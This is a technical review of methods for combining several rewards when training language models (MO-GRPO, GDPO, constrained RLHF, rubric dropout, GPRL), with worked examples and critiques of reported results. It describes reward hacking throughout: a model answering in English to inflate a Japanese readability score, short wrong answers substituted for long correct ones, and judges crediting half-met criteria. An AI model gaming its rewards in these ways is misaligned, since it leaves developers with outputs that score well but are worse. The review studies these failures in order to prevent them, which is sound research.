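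where σ_i is the standard deviation of R_i and K is the number of rewards. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation doesn't affect correlations, so the advantage correlates with R_i exactly as the total does. Because the other rewards are independent of R_i, its covariance with the total is its own variance, σ_i². Dividing that by σ_i and by the standard deviation of the total gives the formula.

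If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 10 and 1, their total has a standard deviation of √101, or about 10.05. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.995 with the first reward and about 0.1 with the second. The first reward accounts for 99% of the variance in the advantage.

Four summaries of the gymnastics post can have exactly these spreads. The last column anticipates the correction that Ichihara and colleagues propose.

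| Summary | Readability | Accuracy | Total | Advantage, sum first | Advantage, normalise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, inaccurate | 30 | 1 | 31 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hard to read, accurate | 10 | 3 | 13 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Readable, accurate | 30 | 3 | 33 | 1.09 | 2 |
| Hard to read, inaccurate | 10 | 1 | 11 | −1.09 | −2 |

When the code sums the rewards first, it reinforces the readable but inaccurate summary almost as strongly as the one that is good in both respects. If the developer had recorded readability on a scale a tenth as large, each reward would have had a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. An arbitrary choice of units can therefore determine what the policy learns. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, has the same bias, because that division rescales all the advantages for a prompt by the same factor.

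### Normalising each reward before adding

MO-GRPO changes the order of the two operations. It normalises each reward among the G answers to a prompt and then adds the results:

$$A_g=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_i(g)-\mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}$$

With K uncorrelated rewards, each now has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its units. Two rewards have equal influence even if they are correlated, but three or more may not. For example, a developer who adds a second readability score that nearly duplicates the first in effect doubles the weight on readability. If the only other reward is independent of these two, the general formula in the paper gives each readability score a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage and the other reward only 0.45.

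Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly picks one of 50 options and receives random rewards. Three rewards measured each option's hidden quality with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also subtracted a tenth of the first. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two less noisy rewards, whereas MO-GRPO improved all three. The experiment shows that MO-GRPO can learn from a clean signal alongside a noisy one, but it does not test trade-offs between rewards, because all three are on average higher for the same options.

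Translation gave a better test of hacking. The team trained models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into readable Japanese or Chinese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was a readability score. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained model's translations with those of the untrained model. The table shows how often it rated the trained model's translations better.

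| Model | Target language | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | Japanese | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Japanese | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | Japanese | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Chinese | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | Chinese | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

Under GRPO, Llama learned to get high Japanese readability scores by writing in English. One such output scored 0.99 on readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. In the Chinese task, 14.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese before training, compared with 68.7% after training with GRPO and 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

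Repairing the faulty reward worked almost as well as reweighting it. Adding a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language raised GRPO's result for Llama in Chinese from 33.2% to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO with the same penalty. Some of the judge's verdicts are also hard to explain by the two rewards. Qwen's Japanese translations scored 0.67 on both measures after MO-GRPO, compared with 0.67 and 0.66 before training, yet the judge preferred them 88.8% of the time. The paper has no human ratings that could show what had improved.

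The third experiment trained models to follow general instructions, using a learned reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and a rule that rewarded answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's reward model score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the starting model as the best outcome when two rewards conflict, but these scores alone don't show whether MO-GRPO reached a good compromise or the model learned very little. They report no separate judgement of quality for this task.

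A dimension that matters more than another should have more influence. Ichihara and colleagues give safety and style as an example, and suggest multiplying each normalised reward by a weight that reflects its importance or reliability. They leave the choice of weights to future work.

When each dimension is normalised separately, GRPO also tends to magnify small, noisy gaps within each one. If a learned accuracy model scores four equally accurate summaries 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, the noise influences the update as much as a real difference in readability does. The published code adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this is too small to help here. If the code had summed the scores before normalising, differences of 0.01 would have been negligible beside a readability score with a spread of 1.

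Fixed scales might avoid both problems. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used those values throughout training. This run showed no reward hacking either, and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They conclude that a sensible scale matters more than normalising within each group. A fixed scale would also avoid magnifying small, noisy differences. However, a scale fitted to one kind of text may suit another badly, because typical scores vary. Llama's Japanese readability, for example, averaged 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts.

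### GDPO and rewards of unequal difficulty

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward separately for a different reason: they argue that GRPO can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Suppose training compares two answers on two checks worth one point each. If the first answer passes neither check and the second passes one, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. They are the same if the second answer passes both. Normalising each check separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 in that case, so passing both checks is reinforced more strongly than passing one.

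GDPO first normalises each reward among the answers to the same prompt, which gives a separate advantage A_k for each reward. It then forms a weighted sum and normalises that sum across all the answers in the batch:

$$S=w_1A_1+\dots+w_KA_K\qquad\qquad \hat A=\frac{S-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(S)}$$

The priority weights w_k apply after the first normalisation, so differences in units no longer distort them. The second normalisation keeps the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards, and some runs failed to converge without it.

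All the rewards in the GDPO experiments came from rules. Programs checked an answer's format, its length, its agreement with a known solution or tool call, the share of tests its code passed, and whether the code ran without errors. The results therefore show how GDPO balances accurate rewards, but give no direct evidence about exploitable reward models. The problem of amplified noise is also harder to see with rules, because answers that pass the same check receive exactly the same score, and a check on which all the answers agree contributes nothing. Learned scores are almost never exactly equal, so even meaningless differences between them can be amplified.

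Over five runs on a tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. In mathematics, the researchers trained for 500 steps with one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO.

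Both methods raised the length reward to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Shortening an answer is much easier than solving a hard problem. To make a 7-billion-parameter model prioritise correctness again, Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The first two reductions barely changed how many answers to problems from the AIME mathematics competition exceeded the length limit. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the constraint.

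The normalisation may be part of the reason. Suppose 15 of 16 answers meet the length limit. The standard deviation of the length reward is then 0.24, and the one long answer gets a length advantage of −3.87. If it is correct and half of the 16 answers are correct, its correctness advantage is 1. With length weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, its weighted sum is −2.9, −1.9 and −0.9, so training discourages a correct answer for being long. At a weight of 0.25, the sum is just above zero. GDPO therefore penalises each violation more heavily as violations become rarer. This effect can't explain why GRPO was also insensitive to the weights.

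A more reliable remedy is to pay for the easy reward only when the answer has passed a threshold t on the hard one:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}}=\begin{cases}r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}}\ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The table gives the total reward for each kind of answer when correctness and length are worth one point each.

| Answer | Separate length reward | Conditional length reward |
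|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

With separate rewards, a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long correct one, so the policy can replace long correct answers with short wrong ones without losing reward. The condition prevents this substitution. For the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, it improved accuracy under both methods but also increased the number of answers that exceeded the limit.

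| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO with the conditional reward is the only version that beat the untrained model on accuracy. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, though, so its 4.4-point lead over GRPO with the same reward amounts to little more than one problem. Changing the weights also had a steadier effect once the length reward was conditional. Conditional rewards could also be useful when the rewards are learned, for example by rewarding an engaging style only in answers that pass an accuracy check. But a policy whose inaccurate answers passed the check would then receive both rewards.

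*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from GDPO when training Qwen coding models of four sizes on seven rule-based rewards. Average scores on four coding tests were 26.0%, 35.6%, 43.3% and 47.3% with GRPO, and 26.0%, 35.4%, 43.4% and 48.9% with GDPO. Only the largest model did noticeably better with GDPO than with GRPO. The paper's own method scored highest at every size, with 28.1%, 36.4%, 45.6% and 51.5%.

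CorrGRPO keeps the summed reward and its weights, and replaces only the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. The new divisor depends on the correlations among the rewards but not on their scales. All the answers to a prompt share this divisor, so in the earlier example the correlations with the advantage would remain 0.995 and 0.1. The method changes how much each prompt counts in the update, but not the balance between rewards. Its good results suggest that imbalance was not the main obstacle in this task, where every reward lay between 0 and 1 and the developers had already chosen sensible weights.

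*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, because it adds their advantages before the update, so conflicting preferences can still interfere with each other. In the readability example, the first two summaries are each good in one respect and bad in the other, so each summary's normalised scores cancel and the policy learns nothing from either.

### Holding each reward at its useful limit

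Normalisation determines how much each reward currently counts, but not when the policy should stop increasing it. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) train the policy to bring each reward to what they call its proxy point, the level beyond which raising it no longer improves quality, and keep it there.

They studied GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the task of continuing everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, which scores the model's reply by matching its words and phrases with those in a human reply. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The true reward was an average of other measures of text overlap and diversity. They chose these measures because the average rose and then fell as training raised either reward, and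 did not intend them to model human preferences.

Their most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each reward at its proxy point. If v_i is the policy's average for reward i and θ_i is the proxy point, training works with

$$L(\pi,\mu)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\sum_i\mu_i\,(v_i-\theta_i)$$

The policy maximises L. The numbers μ_i, known as Lagrange multipliers, serve as the weights of the rewards, and training adjusts them as well:

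$$\mu_i\leftarrow\mu_i+\eta\,(\theta_i-v_i)$$

where η is a learning rate. Suppose the proxy point for intent is 0.48, the policy currently averages 0.44, the multiplier is 0.50 and η is 1. The new multiplier is 0.50 + (0.48 − 0.44), or 0.54, so intent counts for more in the next update. If the average then overshoots to 0.53, the multiplier falls by 0.05 to 0.49. If the reward stays too high, the multiplier eventually becomes negative and training pushes the reward back down. The actual code passes each multiplier through a function that keeps the resulting weight between −1 and 1, because the updates could otherwise become unstable.

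This resembles the controller Ziegler and colleagues used to steer the KL divergence to a target, but here the targets come from measurements of quality. With a single reward, maximising L for a given μ is the same as maximising the reward with a KL penalty of strength 1/μ, so the method amounts to choosing β automatically. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses this form as a baseline, with one learned reward model and a target taken from a gold model's scores.

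Finding the proxy points takes the most compute. Moskovitz and colleagues did ten training runs, each on a single reward without a KL penalty, and plotted the evaluation score against each reward. Because the rewards interacted, a surface fitted to both peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate peaks, and the joint values worked better as targets. The team settled on 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Each run took eight to ten hours on one GPU, so the search used 80 to 100 GPU-hours before the final run began.

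For a fair comparison, ordinary PPO had ten runs in which to find its best fixed weights, but the constrained version still scored higher. It was also more stable when both were trained for three times as long as the tuning runs. Fixed weights that suit one length of run can fail in a longer one, whereas the multipliers adjust to the current reward levels. Targets 10% too low made the score level off early, and targets 10% too high led to over-optimisation.

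Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation needed by searching for the targets during a single run. They trained the policy towards one pair of targets, measured its quality, and used the Nelder–Mead search algorithm to propose the next pair. The search took about 20 hours and gave strong results. They tested only two rewards, and they caution that the range of achievable targets was small, so the first guesses may already have included a reasonable pair.

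Both searches need measurements of true reward, and collecting those from human raters would cost far more than the computing time. A target also specifies only the level of a reward, not how the policy earns it. One run could reach an intent score of 0.48 with sensible replies and another could reach it partly by exploiting the classifier, and the multiplier would treat the two alike.

### Rubrics in long runs

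In 2026, much of the work on separate scores uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions for 600 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they used both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, to grade answers to separate test questions.

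Splitting the reward into criteria did not prevent over-optimisation. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On scientific questions, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues suspect that fixed criteria give the policy a steady target. If a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies the criterion "well-organized", every update reinforces that format. They therefore ignore a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, and ignore the same ones for every answer to a given prompt so that the answers' scores stay comparable. The table shows gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

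| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria reduced the decline, but the scientific scores still fell by 16 to 18 points from their peaks. The peaks with and without dropping were nearly the same in medicine and about two points apart in science, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from the method.

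Near-duplicate criteria make random removal less effective, for the same reason that they distort MO-GRPO. If three criteria express one requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which improved the gold score further.

They compared random removal with POW3R, an adaptive method that gives more weight to the criteria on which the answers to a prompt differ most. In medical runs, POW3R scored below training with the original weights. MO-GRPO does the opposite and reduces the influence of the most variable rewards, so POW3R's lower score is consistent with the worry about variance. It doesn't show that equalising the variances of rubric criteria would have worked.

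The training and gold judges in this study applied the same criteria, so the gap between them can reveal only grading mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated such mistakes from gaps in the rubric. Of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, they measured the share that three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% over a medical run. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A frequent mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

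The stronger judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges assessing overall quality without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the criteria in these datasets had positive weights, and most of the gains came from criteria that reward an answer for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such criteria were associated with longer answers containing more claims. Under such a rubric, a false statement that no criterion covers does not lower the score, so reweighting the existing criteria could not have penalised it.

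Some newer methods change the criteria during the run. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the developers of DR Tulu, a model that writes research reports, kept adding negative criteria as they detected new hacks. *MetaRubric* (2026) adapts the rubric using the policy's own answers and explicitly scores how well an answer's content is supported.

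## A controller that reweights dimensions and tightens the penalty during training

Weights that suit the start of a run can fail later. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) proposes GPRL, which adjusts the weights during training. It takes several dimensions of quality from one learned preference model, normalises each separately, and tracks how much the answers vary in each. If one dimension starts to dominate, a controller lowers its weight, raises the others and strengthens the KL penalty.

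GPRL reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model. Over five epochs, quality held steady with the controller and fell without it. But some of the paper's measurements are hard to reconcile with the explanation that the controller detected reward hacking and corrected it.

### A preference model with paired coordinates

GPRL's dimensions come from the general preference model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues designed for preferences that no single score can express (*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, 2024). A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each answer one score, so its predictions always form a ranking, but people's choices may not. Someone might pick summary A over B because it is more accurate, B over C because it is easier to read, and C over A because it is shorter. Any ranking of the three gets at least one of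 these choices wrong.

The general preference model gives each answer several pairs of coordinates, and each pair forms one dimension. If answer i has the coordinates (a_i, b_i) in some dimension, its score against answer j is

$$s(i,j)=b_i\,a_j-a_i\,b_j$$

For example, an answer at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28 against one at (0.8, 0.6). Swapping the two answers changes only the sign of the score, a property called antisymmetry, so the order in which the model sees them can't change which one it prefers.

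If a were 1 for every answer, the score would be b_i − b_j, the difference between two ordinary rewards. Cycles become possible when both coordinates vary. Suppose each answer lies on a circle of radius 1, at an angle θ. The score is then sin(θ_i − θ_j). If A is at 240°, B at 120° and C at 0°, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of sin 120°, or about 0.87.

The model computes a weighted sum of the dimensions, λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + …, and the logistic function turns the total into a probability. A scale gate sets the weights λ based on the prompt, so accuracy could count for more in a factual question than in a poem. Training needs only ordinary comparisons, and nobody has to say what the dimensions mean.

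Zhang and colleagues tested the general preference model on cyclic preferences using UltraFeedback, which rates answers separately for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following. They switched criteria from one comparison to the next so that the preferences formed a loop. On four such datasets, the general preference model predicted every choice correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model got 50% to 63% right. This shows that the model can learn cycles, but not how often people's preferences are cyclic.

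On RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks a better answer above a worse one, accuracy rose more for the smaller model. It went from 74.9% to 82.3% for the model with 2 billion parameters and from 90.6% to 91.9% for the one with 8 billion.

A richer preference model doesn't prevent over-optimisation by itself. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with general preference optimisation (GPO), which repeatedly samples answers and raises the probability of those that beat the rest. With the 8-billion-parameter preference model, the length-controlled win rate went from 36.0% to 40.8% and back to 39.0% over three rounds, while the average length of answers grew from 1,850 to 3,249. With a Bradley–Terry model, the average length ended at 1,969. (Both papers give these lengths in tokens, but they are probably characters, since GPRL's training runs capped answers at 512 tokens.)

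### From comparisons to advantages

GPRL keeps the preference model fixed and uses it in place of GRPO's reward. For each prompt, the policy writes G answers, eight by default, and the model compares every pair in each dimension. An answer's score in dimension l is its average result against the others:

$$\hat s_l(i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s_l(i,j)$$

The algorithm then divides each score by σ_l, the standard deviation of that dimension's scores within the group, and adds up the dimensions:

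$$A_i=\sum_l m_l\,\lambda_l\,\frac{\hat s_l(i)}{\sigma_l}$$

The multipliers m_l start at 1, and only the controller changes them. The paper's formula also subtracts each dimension's mean, but that mean is always zero because every comparison adds the same amount to one answer's score as it subtracts from the other's. The rest is ordinary GRPO, with a clipped update and a KL penalty whose coefficient β starts at 0.01.

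MO-GRPO and GDPO also normalise each reward separately, but the developer has to supply the rewards. GPRL gets its dimensions from a single set of comparisons.

The averaging step discards most of the preference model's information about cycles. If a group consists of A, B and C from the example above, each answer wins one comparison and loses one by the same margin, so all three advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If the group contains a second answer just like B, A's average rises to 0.29 and C's falls to −0.29. The more often the policy writes B, the larger A's advantage becomes, and once A is common, C's advantage becomes positive. With truly cyclic preferences, a long run might therefore keep shifting from one answer to the next without settling.

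GPRL's average training score is zero in every group, so it cannot rise over a run the way a Bradley–Terry reward does. A developer could still measure progress by comparing new answers with stored ones from the starting model. Umer and colleagues instead use a signal based on how the scores vary.

### Measuring drift and correcting it

At each step t, the monitor computes the variance of the scores in each dimension before normalisation, which would make all the variances equal. It converts them into shares and compares those with the shares at the start of the run:

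$$\alpha_l(t)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s_l)}{\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(\hat s_k)}\qquad\qquad D(t)=\sum_l \alpha_l(t)\,\ln\frac{\alpha_l(t)}{\alpha_l(0)}$$

The drift, D, is a KL divergence between two sets of variance shares, so it doesn't measure how far the policy has moved. Umer and colleagues argue that when a policy starts to exploit one dimension, its answers differ more and more in that dimension and less in the others.

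When the drift exceeds a threshold τ, the controller updates the multipliers and β:

$$m_l\leftarrow\mathcal N\!\left[m_l\left(\frac{\alpha_l(0)}{\alpha_l(t)}\right)^{\gamma}\right]\qquad\qquad \beta\leftarrow\min(\kappa\beta,\ \beta_{\max})$$

Here 𝒩 rescales the multipliers so that they average 1. The default settings are τ = 0.20, γ = 0.5, κ = 1.5 and β_max = 0.20.

Suppose three dimensions each start with a third of the variance, and their shares then move to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The drift is 0.8 × ln 2.4 + 0.2 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.46, which is above the threshold.

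| Dimension | Initial share | Current share | √(initial/current) | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 1.83 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 1.83 | 1.27 |

The new multipliers are the square roots divided by their mean, 1.43. In the same step, β rises from 0.010 to 0.015.

Once the drift is back at or below the threshold, the controller moves each multiplier 1% of the way back to 1 at every step. It also lowers β by 1% per step until β reaches its starting value.

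The controller therefore reacts much faster than it recovers. If the shares in the example stayed at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for eight steps, the first multiplier would fall to about 0.0004, which practically switches that dimension off, and β would reach its ceiling of 0.20. Bringing β back to 0.01 would take about 300 steps. Changing the multipliers reduces the drift only after the policy has learned to write different answers, so the controller can easily overcorrect in the meantime. Umer and colleagues give no guarantee that the process converges, and warn that badly chosen settings could make the drift oscillate.

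### Results over three epochs

Umer and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model and a general preference model with three dimensions on Skywork-Reward, a collection of about 80,000 comparisons. They trained a 2-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter version of each. The policy was Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained on prompts from UltraFeedback.

The table compares GPRL with five other methods, using an 8-billion-parameter model wherever a method needs one. SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model, and SPPO repeatedly trains the policy on how often its answers beat each other. In MT-Bench, conversations on 80 prompts are scored out of 10. In WildBench, answers to 1,024 requests from real users are scored out of 100.

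| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, plain | Average length | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.30% | 37.90% | 1,837 | 7.90 | 35.90 |
| SimPO | 44.70% | 40.50% | 1,825 | 8.03 | 37.05 |
| SPPO, Bradley–Terry | 42.55% | 40.92% | 1,948 | 8.02 | 36.14 |
| GPO, general preference model | 38.98% | 41.54% | 3,249 | 8.03 | 35.98 |
| GRPO, Bradley–Terry | 41.92% | 40.51% | 1,893 | 7.69 | 35.41 |
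| GPRL | 56.51% | 48.33% | 1,600 | 8.33 | 37.98 |

GPRL did best on every quality measure and wrote the shortest answers. It led GRPO by 14.6 points with the length correction and 7.8 without it, so nearly half of the larger lead comes from the correction. On WildBench, it beat SimPO by less than a point. On Arena-Hard, it won 1.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 0.8%, a difference of two or three prompts out of 500.

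Some of the comparisons are also less direct than they appear in the table. The AlpacaEval figures for SPPO and GPO exactly match those of Zhang and colleagues, so they probably come from that earlier paper. GPRL's short answers may be partly due to the 512-token cap, which makes GRPO's length of 1,893 a fairer comparison than GPO's 3,249. Umer and colleagues evaluated GRPO at the third epoch, after its performance had peaked. In their appendix, they report 43.18% for GRPO instead of 41.92%, but don't say which epoch that figure comes from.

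The appendix also reports GPRL runs on three other policies. Length-controlled win rates reached 58.27% for Llama 3.1 8B, 63.79% for Qwen3 8B and 74.31% for Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma result is only 1.9 points above a published SimPO result for the same model. None of these runs has a GRPO counterpart, so they show that GPRL works on other models but not that it outperforms GRPO on them.

An automated judge produced the AlpacaEval verdicts, with no human raters. Umer and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their preference models all come from a single collection of comparisons. They add that GPRL can't recover an aspect of quality that the preference model doesn't capture, and that normalisation amplifies any biases the model has learned. No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

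### Which part of the method brings the gain

The paper attributes the gain to keeping the dimensions separate, but its ablations (runs with one component changed or removed) make that less certain. All the win rates in the table are length-controlled and taken after three epochs, and the lengths are for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Version | 2B | 8B | Average length, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
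| GRPO, Bradley–Terry reward | 39.87% | 41.92% | 1,893 |
| GPRL, one dimension | 39.92% | 44.21% | 1,738 |
| GPRL, three dimensions, shared normalisation | 47.13% | 52.34% | 2,104 |
| GPRL, three dimensions, no controller | 47.13% | 52.84% | 1,742 |
| GPRL, complete | 51.08% | 56.51% | 1,600 |

With one dimension, the variance share is always 1 and the drift is always zero, so the controller can't act. The rise from 44.21% to 52.84% therefore comes from the extra dimensions and their separate normalisation, and the last 3.67 points come from switching on the controller. With the controller on, two dimensions reached 51.86%, four reached 56.18% and six reached 55.74%. Umer and colleagues suspect that extra dimensions pick up noise, which normalisation then amplifies.

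In the version with shared normalisation, the algorithm divides all three dimensions by the same number. With equal weights, the advantage is then proportional to the preference model's total score, just as if GRPO had used that total as a single reward. Apart from the controller's adjustments, this version is GRPO with a scalar reward, and it still beat GRPO with the Bradley–Terry reward by 10.4 points. Separate normalisation added 4.2 points and shortened the answers considerably. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from something other than keeping the dimensions apart in the update. (The two identical figures of 47.13% in the 2B column may be a coincidence or a copying error. The runs had different average lengths.)

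The experiments don't explain why the preference model might have worked better in training. The paper describes weights λ that depend on the prompt, but its table of settings lists them as uniform and the component that computes them as disabled. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the scale gate in an 8-billion-parameter model with three dimensions, its RewardBench accuracy fell from 91.86% to 90.68%, almost the same as the Bradley–Terry model's 90.56%. Accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to how a reward model performs in training, so the preference model may still have been much better there.

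Uniform weights cause a deeper problem by leaving the meaning of the dimensions undetermined. For any two dimensions, we can replace the first pair of coordinates with the sum of the two pairs divided by √2, and the second pair with their difference divided by √2. This changes the individual scores but not their total for any pair of answers. If the model was trained with equal weights, the comparisons constrain only the total, so they provide no basis for choosing between the two versions. Yet the two versions can produce different normalised advantages, variance shares and drift.

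Umer and colleagues write that the three dimensions specialise in roughly distinguishable contrasts, such as helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. They report no test of these labels. One could check them by editing answers to change only their length or accuracy, then measuring which dimension changes. If each dimension mixed several qualities, reducing the weight of one would also reduce the reward for any good qualities in it.

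Separate normalisation can magnify errors, as in MO-GRPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) warns that GRPO can give a spuriously extreme score a disproportionately large advantage, and in GPRL this can happen in each dimension. If seven of eight answers tie and the eighth scores slightly higher by mistake, the eighth answer's normalised advantage is √7, or about 2.65.

### The proposition about exploiting one dimension

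Umer and colleagues argue mathematically that using separate dimensions makes exploitation harder. They compare a balanced policy with one that exploits a single dimension, doing better in it and worse in all the others. Under their second proposition, the exploiting policy receives the smaller advantage when its weighted losses in the other dimensions exceed its weighted gain in the exploited one.

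The proposition is nearly circular, because the total advantage is the weighted sum across dimensions and so falls exactly when the losses outweigh the gain. Suppose a balanced answer has weighted advantages of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, for a total of 0.8. A padded answer with 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5 scores lower, at 0.5. If padding does less harm in the other dimensions, giving 1.5, −0.1 and −0.1, the padded answer scores higher, at 1.3. The proposition doesn't establish which case is more likely.

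The paper contrasts this with scalar rewards, under which the exploiting policy always wins if its reward is higher, but the comparison assumes that the scalar reward already gives the exploit a higher score. A scalar reward that weighted the same qualities in the same way would also reject the padded answer in the first case. Normalisation usefully limits how much any one dimension can contribute to the advantage, but it limits dimensions that measure something important just as much.

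### Whether the controller explains the stability

The strongest evidence for the controller comes from runs of five epochs. The table shows length-controlled win rates at the end of each.

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | off | 45.39% | 48.62% | 47.13% | 43.85% | 39.27% |
| 2B | on | 45.62% | 48.93% | 51.08% | 50.81% | 50.18% |
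| 8B | off | 49.74% | 55.92% | 52.84% | 51.46% | 47.82% |
| 8B | on | 49.83% | 53.96% | 56.51% | 56.84% | 56.47% |

Quality levels off near its peak with the controller, but rises and then falls without it, as in other over-optimised runs. By the fifth epoch, the difference is 8.65 points for the larger preference model and 10.91 for the smaller one.

The benefit looks smaller if a developer can stop training at the right time. With the larger model, the best result was 55.92% without the controller, after two epochs, and 56.84% with it, after four. The uncontrolled run was almost two points ahead at the end of the second epoch. With the smaller model, the controller raised the best result from 48.62% to 51.08%. The flat curve is more valuable than the higher best result for a developer who can't measure quality often.

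The reported drift doesn't fit the proposed mechanism well. At the end of the third epoch, drift in the uncontrolled runs was 0.11 with the larger model and 0.18 with the smaller one. Both are below 0.20, the threshold at which the controller starts to act, yet the controller's reported gains by then were 3.67 and 3.95 points. If drift had never crossed the threshold, the controlled and uncontrolled runs would have used the same algorithm, and any difference between them would have been due to chance.

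The paper reports the drift only at the end of an epoch, so the drift may have briefly crossed the threshold and fallen back. But the test of different thresholds makes the puzzle harder. These are the results for the larger model after three epochs.

| Threshold τ | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | Final drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.44% | 1,538 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 55.21% | 1,571 | 0.03 |
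| 0.20 | 56.51% | 1,600 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 55.62% | 1,684 | 0.08 |
| No controller | 52.84% | 1,742 | 0.11 |

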